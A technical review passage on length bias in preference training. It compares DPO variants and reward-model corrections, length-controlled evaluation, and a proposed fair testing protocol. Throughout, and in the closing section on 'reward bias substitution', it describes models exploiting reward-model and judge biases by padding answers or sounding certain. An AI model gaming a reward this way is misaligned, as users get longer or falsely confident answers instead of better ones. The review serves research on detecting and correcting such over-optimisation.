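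### A length term inside the loss

Park and colleagues put the penalty into the DPO objective. They start from the usual trade-off between reward and KL divergence, but replace the reward r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α|y|, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The solution becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for the reward gives the implicit reward plus α|y|, along with the usual term in Z(x), which cancels. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives length-regularised DPO, often called R-DPO:

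R-DPO loss = −log σ(Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

Here Δ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, as in ordinary DPO. The length term is positive when the chosen answer is longer because it accounts for part of the preference, which leaves less for the model to learn. The weight on a pair's gradient changes from σ(−Δ) to σ(−Δ − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)), so pairs with a longer chosen answer affect training less and pairs with a shorter one affect it more. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

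For a pair of answers with 300 and 150 tokens and α = 0.005, the length term is 0.005 × 150 = 0.75 if the longer answer is chosen and −0.75 if the shorter one is. Δ is zero at the start of training, so ordinary DPO pushes with strength 0.50 in both cases. If the chosen answer's log-ratio is later 4 nats and the rejected answer's is −2, the lead at β = 0.1 is 0.6.

| | DPO, either answer chosen | R-DPO, longer answer chosen | R-DPO, shorter answer chosen |
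|---|---|---|---|
| Push at the start | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Loss at a lead of 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Push at a lead of 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Lead at which the push falls to 0.10 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 2.95 |

R-DPO reduces the push towards longer answers but never reverses a label. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.003 points per token before labelling made the 150-token answer beat the 300-token one. Using the same value for α in the R-DPO loss still pushes the model towards the longer answer, but with an initial strength of 0.39 instead of 0.50.

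Park and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 compare 256 answers from each model with the preferred answers in the data. This comparison is the source of the result mentioned earlier, that penalised models at a low β had win rates 15 to 20 points higher than unpenalised models at β = 0.5 with answers of the same length.

These gains don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the lower β also let the models move further from the reference policy. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on the dialogues and lowered it slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The penalty does let a developer use a lower β without making the answers longer. Because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, keeping the same win rate with much shorter ones is still a good result.

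The length gap in the dialogue data implies a preference of about 0.0007 points per token. Park and colleagues used penalties of up to 0.01, about 14 times as large, and the answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's. If the labelled preference were the only cause of the growth, a penalty of that size should have made the answers shorter.

The length penalty changes the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it doesn't prevent the over-optimisation that Rafailov and colleagues observed. They suggest the penalty may even make over-optimisation worse. Their penalised model did better than ordinary DPO once they accounted for length. GPT-4's bias towards longer summaries could explain some of the penalised model's lower win rate at low KL divergence.

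### Changing how much each token counts

SamPO, by Lu and colleagues, leaves the labels and the logistic loss alone and changes the sum. If the shorter answer has m tokens, it draws m tokens at random from the longer answer and compares two sums of equal size:

Δ = β Σ_{t in S_w} log(π_θ(y_w,t)/π_ref(y_w,t)) − β Σ_{t in S_l} log(π_θ(y_l,t)/π_ref(y_l,t))

S_w and S_l each contain m token positions, and every token's probability still depends on all the text before it. The tokens left out of the sample contribute nothing to that update.

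LD-DPO, by Liu and colleagues, instead discounts the part of the longer answer that extends past the end of the shorter one:

log π̂(y|x) = Σ_{t ≤ m} log π(y_t|x, y_<t) + α Σ_{t > m} log π(y_t|x, y_<t)

With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and with α = 0 training ignores everything after token m. (This α is a discount between 0 and 1, unlike the penalty per token in R-DPO.)

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, use the average log-probability per token and drop the reference policy altogether:

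SimPO loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

With the margin γ, the gradient weight on a pair falls below one half only once the chosen answer leads by more than γ. SimPO argues for averaging log-probabilities over tokens on the grounds that longer answers have lower totals. When the chosen answer is longer, a loss based on totals forces the model to inflate the probability of long text to put that answer ahead.

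For the same pair of responses, 300 and 150 tokens long, the losses weight each token's gradient as shown below. β and the push on the pair scale all of these weights.

| Loss | Tokens of the longer answer | Tokens of the shorter answer | Total weight, longer and shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and R-DPO | 300 at weight 1 | 150 at weight 1 | 300 and 150 |
| SamPO | 150 random tokens at weight 1 | 150 at weight 1 | 150 and 150 |
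| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | First 150 at weight 1, last 150 at 0.5 | 150 at weight 1 | 225 and 150 |
| SimPO | 300 at weight 1/300 | 150 at weight 1/150 | 1 and 1 |

Lu and colleagues trained models with SamPO on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. For Tulu2-13B, SamPO shortened the average answer from DPO's 372 tokens to 339 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.0% to 17.6%. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, length fell from 422 to 375 tokens and the win rate rose from 23.2% to 32.0%. They also tried averaging over tokens and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers. For Tulu2-13B, this shortened answers more, to 283 tokens, but the win rate was 14.5%.

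SamPO also did better than DPO on a much larger model. In a test with 30 annotators, a 72-billion-parameter model gave acceptable answers 78% of the time after SamPO and 72% after DPO. The test measured the quality of the answers but did not measure their length.

**LD-DPO.** Liu and colleagues trained six models with LD-DPO on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval prompts, the models' answers were 8% to 39% shorter than with DPO (reported as 10% to 40% in the abstract), and their length-controlled win rates were 2 to 5 points higher. All six models also gave shorter answers than they had before preference training.

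For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the discount reduced the average length from 393 tokens to 352 when applied only to chosen answers, 351 when applied only to rejected answers, and 308 when applied to both. Length fell quickly as α decreased from 1 to 0.5 and slowly below 0.5, while quality was best at 0.5. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the later tokens of a long answer also reflect real preferences, which a stronger discount discards.

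**SimPO.** Meng and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each UltraFeedback prompt five times and used PairRM to pick the best and worst answers. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 44.7%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. SimPO's answers averaged 1,825 characters and DPO's 1,837, both slightly shorter than the 1,899 before training. This experiment therefore supports SimPO as a way to improve quality, but there was no length growth for it to correct. Answers from Meng and colleagues' best model, built on Gemma-2-9B-it with a stronger reward model, did grow, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters.

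SimPO has no reference policy, so it relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the model close to where it started, which isn't always enough. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, SimPO's answers shrank to an average of 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, but the SimPO model replied only "Sure!". GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so the problem would not have been visible from the win rate alone.

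### Averaging with a reference policy

A variant of DPO averages the log-ratio over tokens but keeps the reference policy. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) calls it LN-DPO and credits it with more concise answers and more stable training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares preference datasets, applied it to eight open models, using a β of 5 for seven of them and 0.5 for the other.

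Averaging over tokens in effect divides β by the answer's length, so a β of 5 acts like 0.005 for a 1,000-token answer. The constraint on the model is therefore weakest for long answers, the opposite of what a developer worried about length would choose. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* reports that adding length normalisation clearly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and notes that the normalisation in effect reduces β.

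### Comparing the losses

Liu and colleagues compared all four losses with ordinary DPO on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate for two of their models.

| Method | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 326, 38.3% | 373, 34.1% |
| DPO | 393, 40.2% | 437, 35.6% |
| SimPO | 374, 39.1% | 430, 35.1% |
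| SamPO | 368, 40.8% | 399, 37.1% |
| R-DPO | 318, 41.1% | 365, 38.9% |
| LD-DPO | 308, 44.0% | 356, 40.9% |

R-DPO and LD-DPO removed all of the growth in length, while SimPO and SamPO removed less than 60% of it. The comparison favours LD-DPO, though, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its discount but list only one setting for each of the other methods.

Lu and colleagues found a different ranking with the same dataset and one of the same models. In their tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, R-DPO, SimPO and SamPO all produced answers of about 376 tokens, with length-controlled win rates of 27.4%, 31.3% and 32.0% respectively. In both papers, the newly proposed method performed best.

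Different penalty settings explain some of the disagreement, and a penalty that works on one dataset may be useless or harmful on another. For R-DPO, *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) got its best validation results with a penalty of 0.003 per token. Liu and colleagues used 0.05, and Park and colleagues used up to 0.5 on the summaries, which are short and differ in length by only a few tokens. When *BA-DPO* tried 0.02 on MultiPref, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the reference model's average.

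*BA-DPO* proposes to learn the correction instead. It adds a bias term to the DPO lead in the same place as R-DPO's length term:

loss = −log σ(Δ + θ(δ_w − δ_l))

Here δ is 1 for an answer with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ, which represents the annotators' bias towards long answers, together with the model. If the chosen answer is the long one, a positive θ accounts for part of the preference, so training pushes the model less strongly towards that answer.

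The paper tested the methods on MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and averaged the results of three training runs per method. To check for bias without a judge model, it measured how well the implicit reward predicted people's choices on new pairs. The "accuracy gap" in the table is the accuracy on pairs with one long answer minus the accuracy on pairs with answers of similar length, in percentage points.

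| Method | 0.5B model: tokens | Accuracy gap | 8B model: tokens | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO, 0.005 per token | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |

R-DPO removed 77% of the growth in answer length in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. *BA-DPO* interprets its negative gap as a bias towards short answers. That may be right, but a model that judged only quality could also be worse at predicting people's choices on these pairs, because those choices partly reflect length. SamPO narrowed the gap but did not shorten answers here.

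BA-DPO removed only about half of the growth, but that may be enough. The paper proves that the labels alone can't show whether long answers deserve a higher reward or all the annotators share the same bias. In MultiPref, the long answer won 73% of the time. These choices alone don't determine how much of that preference the loss should remove, so the developer has to decide or use other evidence of quality.

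In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which used synthetic preference pairs to update a model's knowledge, SamPO instead made outputs too short. By the end of training, they had shrunk to two words, although the model scored higher than with ordinary DPO on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark (57.3 against 54.6). Outputs can therefore grow or shrink even when the loss uses equal numbers of tokens.

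DICE's length term carries over directly to best-of-N (BoN) sampling, because a system can return the sample with the highest penalised score. But BoN has no training pairs to balance and no loss to change, so length-balanced pairs, R-DPO, SamPO, LD-DPO and SimPO have no BoN counterpart. If a model trained with LD-DPO gave shorter answers than uncorrected BoN, the difference could come from the length correction, from using DPO instead of BoN, or from both. Developers can therefore rank these corrections only against other ways of running DPO, starting from the same model and preference pairs and trying a similar number of settings for each.

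## Testing the same corrections under both algorithms

Zhao and colleagues tested four reward models under both BoN and DPO: an uncorrected one, one with a fixed length penalty, ODIN, and their own FiMi-RM, which fits a curve to the length bias and then removes the bias through training. They built a version of each on Qwen2.5-7B and another on Gemma2-9B.

The training data came from Anthropic's dialogues, with 30,000 examples for SFT, 30,000 for the reward models and 8,000 pairs for DPO. Under BoN, each reward model selected one of eight answers from the SFT model for each AlpacaEval prompt. For DPO, each reward model relabelled the same 8,000 pairs, and training ran for one epoch with β = 0.1. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the change from the result with the uncorrected reward model.

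| Reward model | Qwen, BoN | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, BoN | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 148 | 254 | 179 | 267 |
| Length penalty | 144 (−3%) | 227 (−11%) | 158 (−12%) | 250 (−6%) |
| ODIN | 115 (−22%) | 244 (−4%) | 168 (−6%) | 214 (−20%) |
| FiMi-RM | 125 (−16%) | 174 (−31%) | 123 (−31%) | 189 (−29%) |

On Qwen, ODIN shortened answers the most of any correction under BoN and the least under DPO. On Gemma, its effect was small under BoN and large under DPO. ODIN therefore doesn't consistently suit one algorithm better than the other. FiMi-RM had the largest effect in three of the four combinations of model and algorithm.

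Some of these ranks depend on whether length is measured in tokens or characters. Under BoN on Gemma, the length penalty gave shorter answers than ODIN in tokens but longer ones in characters (712 compared with 684).

### Why the ranking changes

The table shows each reward model's accuracy on 5,000 test examples, split by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. The "picks longer" columns estimate how often the reward model scores the longer answer higher, calculated using the fact that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs.

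| Reward model | Qwen: longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Picks longer | Gemma: longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Picks longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

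Overall accuracy stayed within 1.4 points of the uncorrected reward model's. FiMi-RM came closest to the human rate of 58% on Qwen and fell slightly below it on Gemma.

These estimates track the DPO results well. On Gemma, the more often a reward model picked the longer answer, the longer the DPO model's answers were. The same holds on Qwen, except that ODIN and the length penalty, which are almost tied, are in reverse order. The BoN results don't follow this pattern. On Qwen, ODIN picked the longer test answer more often than FiMi-RM did, but its BoN selections were shorter.

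The likely reason is that the test pairs and the DPO pairs come from the same dialogue dataset, while the BoN candidates are the SFT model's own answers to AlpacaEval prompts. A reward model's preference for length can differ between these two sets of answers, so the change in ranking may be mainly due to the source of the answers rather than the algorithms.

Corrections also differ in which answer lengths they favour. Under BoN on Qwen, ODIN mostly moved selections from long answers to medium ones, whereas FiMi-RM selected more short ones. A few very long answers can raise the average considerably, so a correction that avoids them can have the lower average length of the two without favouring short answers.

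### Win rates under both methods

The judge, GPT-4, compared each answer with the SFT model's. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one.

| Reward model | Qwen, BoN | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, BoN | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.3%, 73.8% | 58.6%, 61.7% | 62.9%, 65.8% | 57.4%, 59.8% |
| Length penalty | 69.2%, 74.5% | 57.7%, 62.9% | 62.7%, 65.6% | 57.8%, 60.0% |
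| ODIN | 71.4%, 75.6% | 58.9%, 63.2% | 63.5%, 65.2% | 58.0%, 61.2% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6%, 76.4% | 62.2%, 67.3% | 66.7%, 67.8% | 59.5%, 61.6% |

The ranking by length-controlled win rate is much steadier than the ranking by length. FiMi-RM is always first and ODIN second, but ODIN's lead over the uncorrected reward model is about three points in one column and roughly half a point in the others.

A half-point difference is well within the noise. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports standard deviations of 1.25 to 1.47 points for its AlpacaEval win rates, and these deviations reflect only the choice of prompts. If two win rates each have an independent error of 1.4 points, their difference has an error of 2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4 points to be distinguishable from noise. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the error somewhat, while differences between training runs increase it. FiMi-RM's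 gains range from 2.1 to 4.3 points, so none of them is conclusive alone.

The raw win rates strengthen the case for FiMi-RM. Its answers were shorter than the uncorrected reward model's in every column and still won more often before any adjustment, which a judge's preference for length can't explain.

FiMi-RM also gave the best results on two other benchmarks after DPO. On MT-Bench, which grades multi-turn conversations, Qwen scored 4.82 and Gemma 3.99 with FiMi-RM, compared with 4.44 and 3.53 with the uncorrected reward model. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, both models' accuracy was 1.6 points higher with FiMi-RM. The length penalty lowered Qwen's scores on both benchmarks.

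### FiMi-RM with SimPO, GRPO and other data

Zhao and colleagues ran three further tests on Qwen, comparing only FiMi-RM with the uncorrected reward model. Each result gives the length in characters, then the length-controlled win rate.

| Setting | Uncorrected | FiMi-RM | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN | 638, 68.3% | 543, 72.6% | −15% |
| DPO | 1,089, 58.6% | 757, 62.2% | −30% |
| SimPO | 711, 53.7% | 549, 55.0% | −23% |
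| GRPO | 1,285, 58.8% | 999, 67.4% | −22% |
| BoN, reward models trained on RLHFlow data | 1,627, 62.0% | 1,595, 66.6% | −2% |

Win rate rose most with GRPO, which fits the fact that GRPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order. SimPO without any correction produced shorter answers than DPO with FiMi-RM, but its answers won less often.

The last row is unusual because on RLHFlow, which combines preference data from eight sources, FiMi-RM barely shortened the answers but still raised the win rate by 4.6 points. Almost none of that gain can come from length, so FiMi-RM may improve the choice of answers in some other way. The small change in length also means that the 15% reduction in the first row depends on the training data.

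Another set of tests varied FiMi-RM itself, using BoN on Qwen. Replacing the fitted curve with a straight line gave answers of 501 characters and a win rate of 71.7%, so a straight line provides most of the benefit. A polynomial did worse than no correction, with answers of 722 characters and a win rate of 67.1%.

The curve beats the straight line by 0.9 points, which is less than an unexplained 1-point discrepancy in the results. The uncorrected reward model has a length-controlled win rate of 68.25% in the main comparison and 69.25% in this one. Its raw win rate and length are identical in both, so one of the two figures is probably a typo.

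### What the FiMi-RM study leaves open

The study doesn't give the length of the SFT model's answers, so readers can't tell how much of the length growth each correction removed. If the SFT answers averaged 110 tokens on Qwen, uncorrected BoN added 38 tokens and ODIN removed 33 of them, which would be a good correction. If they averaged 130, BoN added only 18, and ODIN would have overcorrected by making the answers 15 tokens shorter than the SFT model's.

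Percentage reductions in length don't compare well across the two algorithms, because DPO answers had grown far more and so had more length to remove.

The results also omit KL divergence, and this omission matters more for DPO. Under BoN the divergence depends almost entirely on N, so optimisation strength was about the same for all four reward models, at most 1.20 nats. With DPO, different labels can move the model by different amounts even when β and the learning rate are the same. Shorter answers could therefore be partly due to weaker training, although FiMi-RM's higher win rates make this unlikely to be the full explanation.

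Ranking methods at a single β is unreliable. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), DPO's length-controlled win rate was 19.2% at β = 0.01, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. That spread is larger than any gap between corrections in the FiMi-RM study. The ranking of methods also changed with β. A variant called β-DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO at 0.01 (16.6%), higher at 0.1 (10.8%) and lower again at 0.3.

The comparison between the corrections may also have been uneven. The length penalty used one fixed coefficient, and a larger one would have shortened the answers further under both algorithms. FiMi-RM used part of its training on the fitting network, so its reward model received about 590 updates, compared with 938 for the uncorrected model. Less training might itself weaken a length bias, but the failure of the polynomial version suggests that it didn't cause the shorter answers.

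Finally, each result comes from one run. Lamparth and colleagues count seven settings in which FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate while shortening the output, but none of these results has an estimate of uncertainty. Even if the individual gains are uncertain, improvement in all seven settings is hard to attribute to chance.

### Other corrections tested under both methods

*RRM* comes closest to being a second study. Its correction adds training pairs with answers to other prompts. An answer that belongs to the prompt is always labelled the winner over one that doesn't, and two misplaced answers are labelled a tie. Since the misplaced answers are drawn at random, features such as length no longer help predict the winner.

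This correction made the answers BoN selected over 40% shorter. With DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 33.5% to 52.5% and the MT-Bench score from 7.27 to 8.31. The correction therefore helped with both algorithms. However, length may account for only part of the gain, because the correction targets every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues also describe CROME, a 2026 method that adds synthetic pairs to the training data and that improved results under both BoN and DPO. After three rounds of DPO, CROME had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the uncorrected reward model, and its answers were only 4% shorter.

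Local regression, the calibration method by Huang and colleagues, has a more mixed record. It raised length-controlled win rates by 7 to 10 points in their DPO experiments. Fein and colleagues later compared it with their own linear probe under BoN, using the same 64 answers per AlpacaEval prompt for both corrections. The table shows the correlation between score and length within each prompt, and the win rate against the uncorrected reward model's selections, where 50% means no change.

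| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected | Probe | Local regression | Win rate: probe | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

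Local regression made all three Skywork models favour short answers, but it still passed the pooled test, where the average size of the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. On GSM8K maths problems, local regression lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Local regression may have worked better with DPO than with BoN only because the reward models differed. Huang and colleagues used FsfairX and GRM, while most of the reward models here had little length bias left to correct.

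A correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better answers. After the probe brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation almost to zero, the answers the model selected lost to those it had selected without the correction.

### Limits of length-controlled win rates

Most of these comparisons rest on the length-controlled win rate. Dubois and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions, and some sensitivity to length remained. When they asked Claude 2.1 to be concise or verbose, its length-controlled win rate ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the requested length, and one model's rate moved between 23% and 29%.

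Not all of that is error. A concise answer may leave out something useful, and the regression is supposed to count this against it.

A more basic problem arises when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. In the extreme case where every answer is at least two standard deviations longer, the tanh in the regression's length term stays between 0.96 and 1. The term is then practically constant, so the regression can't separate it from the model's overall strength.

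The penalty on a large length weight then assigns most of the credit to strength, so length control removes too little of the effect of length. This may be why length control lowered the uncorrected DPO model's win rate on Qwen less than it lowered BoN's, even though the DPO answers were far longer. If so, length-controlled win rates overstate DPO's performance relative to BoN.

Fein and colleagues raise a related objection. The adjustment is fitted across all prompts, but BoN chooses among responses to a single prompt, and the value of extra length varies by prompt.

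### Length-matched references

Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by having the judge compare each of the model's answers with a reference answer in the same length range. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words.

Twenty-five people checked the result by judging GPT-4 answers written under different prompts, with five people assigned to each part of the data. The "quality" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. All figures are win rates.

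| Prompt | Judge, ordinary reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, ordinary reference | Judge, matched reference | People, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled win rate for being far from people's votes against the ordinary reference. Those votes compare answers of different lengths, a difference the controlled rate is meant to remove, so people's votes against the matched references are a fairer test. By that test, the controlled rate is 6 points too high for concise answers, 2 too low for detailed ones and 10 too low for the quality prompt.

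The error for concise answers was much larger with other models. Llama3-70B's concise answers had a controlled win rate of 25.7%, but people preferred them to matched references only 7.2% of the time. For Qwen1.5-72B the figures were 31.0% and 8.6%. Length control can therefore overrate short answers, and a correction could raise its controlled win rate just by shortening answers. FiMi-RM's raw win rates rose too, so this effect can't account for all of its gains.

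The same benchmark gives an estimate of how much of DPO's gains comes from length. Hu and colleagues tested TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model size | Growth in answer length | Gain, ordinary references | Gain, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 39% | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 44% | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 45% | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained once lengths matched, so DPO did improve the answers. The share depends on the scale, though, because all the models started with higher win rates against the matched references, and a gain of one percentage point is proportionally smaller at 8% than at 4%. In log-odds, the scale that the length-control regression uses, only 53% to 67% of the gain remained.

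AdapAlpaca forces GPT-4 to write references to a set length, which may change their quality as well as their length, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Its length ranges are also wide. The average answers in the FiMi-RM study were 115 to 267 tokens long, or roughly 90 to 200 words, so most of them would be compared with the same references under both BoN and DPO. Comparing those models would require narrower ranges.

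### A fair comparison

ODIN's results depend heavily on the test protocol. It beat ordinary reward models in its developers' tests, which compared answers of equal length, but not in Bu and colleagues' tests, which compared policies at the same training step. In Kim and colleagues' tests it did worse than no correction. However, Lamparth and colleagues note that the ODIN policy in those tests also scored below the SFT model it started from (12.2% compared with 17.0%), which may point to a faulty reimplementation.

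A fair test of corrections under both algorithms would start from one reference policy and sample, say, 64 answers to every prompt with the same settings. Every reward model would score the same answers. On the test prompts, BoN would pick the highest-scoring answer. On the training prompts, the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers would form each DPO pair. Both algorithms would then use answers from the same source, which would remove the main ambiguity in the FiMi-RM study. The training and test prompts should also cover similar kinds of request.

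BoN needs no further sampling, because the stored answers give results for every N up to 64. DPO needs a separate run for each β, and the best learning rate may change with β. The DPO runs can follow *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), which trained each method with at least six values of β and usually four learning rates for each, kept the best learning rate, and plotted the length-controlled win rate against KL divergence.

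Each correction also has its own settings, such as the size of a length penalty, and should get a similar amount of tuning. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first searched over the main settings of each method at a fixed learning rate, then tried four more learning rates on the two best combinations. Under this scheme, DPO gets 15 runs and SimPO gets 20, which is close to equal. The tuning should use separate prompts, since choosing the best of 20 runs on the test prompts would inflate the result.

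Two baselines help to interpret the outcome. Comparison with the uncorrected reward model shows what the correction changed, and comparison with a length-only reward shows how much of that change the judge would reward for length alone. The length-only reward can be the one Singhal and colleagues used for PPO, which ignores content and is highest at a target length. The developer sets the target so that the average answer length matches the corrected model's, then uses this reward both to select BoN answers and to label DPO pairs. If a correction can't beat this baseline, it has changed the length without choosing better answers.

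For every run, the developer should record average length, the reference policy's length, raw and length-controlled win rates, and KL divergence. Plotting length and quality separately against KL lets the developer compare runs at equal optimisation strength, using the benchmark derived earlier for how much length should grow. The developer should also track traits other than length and, where possible, support the win rates with length-matched comparisons or problems with checkable answers.

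DPO runs need repeating with different random seeds, and BoN needs fresh samples. Lamparth and colleagues used four seeds for each penalty in their GRPO experiment. They also recommend testing at least two reference policies from different model families. They prove that a correction can have identical benchmark results in four cases that differ only in the reference policy, yet succeed in one case and make the optimised model worse in another.

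Testing the corrections takes much more compute under DPO than under BoN. With five reward models (the uncorrected one, three corrections and the length-only reward), four values of β and three seeds, DPO needs 60 training runs for each reference policy, before any tuning. BoN on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts needs 51,520 sampled answers, which each reward model scores once. A developer with a small budget can run the full BoN comparison first and save the DPO runs for the corrections that pass it, provided that the DPO pairs come from the same reference policy.

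## Checking what a correction changes besides length

Removing length from a reward model's score changes which answers score highest, but best-of-N sampling (BoN) and DPO still optimise the score just as strongly. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per token and an extra 0.5 points for sounding certain. A 120-token answer that admits some doubt scores 1.2, and a 60-token answer that sounds certain scores 1.1. A penalty that exactly cancels the length reward changes these scores to 0 and 0.5, so BoN now returns the answer that sounds certain, and the DPO label now marks it as preferred. Before the correction, the longer answer's extra length reward had outweighed the reward for certainty.

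Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution. It can happen whenever a reward model has several biases and the traits it rewards are correlated.

### Possible outcomes of a correction

The framework compares two optimised policies, one trained or selected with the original reward model and one with the corrected version. The outcome depends on whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted trait other than length changed. An unwanted trait is one that does not affect quality when the other traits are held fixed.

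| True quality | Other unwanted traits unchanged | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest to mistake for success, because the gain from removing the length bias hides the cost of the side effect.

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because length carried useful information about quality. To find out which, a developer can apply the correction at, say, 25%, 50% and 75% strength. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length probably carried useful information about quality. With BoN, this test needs no new samples.

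The framework counts a change in either direction as substitution. A correction that made answers shorter and less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter or agree with the user) would be labelled a contaminated success if quality rose, although most developers would welcome both changes. Developers should therefore record the direction of each change and not rely on the label.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

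Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any combination of such measures, and it holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

The proof varies only the reference policy and holds the test set, the reward model and the correction fixed. The test scores are therefore identical, but the optimised policies differ because each reference policy combines traits differently.

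For example, let true quality be accuracy, and let the reward model add up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length. If the traits are jointly normal, removing length changes the average of each other trait in the KL-regularised solution by

change in trait = −(correlation between the trait and length) / β

The table sets β to 1 and adapts the proof's four reference policies, adding a fifth.

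| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

In the second and third rows, the reference policy's shorter answers are also its more confident ones, so favouring length less means favouring confidence more. The published proof instead uses a correlation of +0.5, which makes the second trait fall. This still counts as substitution under the definition, although the word suggests that the second trait rises. The theorem also holds with the sign reversed.

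Despite the theorem, test scores can be a fair guide to average performance. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under BoN and 0.61 under PPO. But test scores may not show what a particular correction did to a particular policy.

The proof also relies on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the reference policy. If they come from the reference policy, a developer can reweight them to estimate what optimisation would do. For BoN, the weights given earlier for estimating length from a stored pool work equally well for confidence or accuracy. For the KL-regularised solution, the weights are proportional to exp(r/β) within each prompt. This second estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives, and a trained DPO model may not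 match the KL-regularised solution.

A matching theorem states that outputs from both optimised policies are enough, provided the developer measures true quality and every unwanted trait on each. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the developer can then read the outcome off the first table. The practical difficulty is choosing the traits and finding a trustworthy measure of quality.

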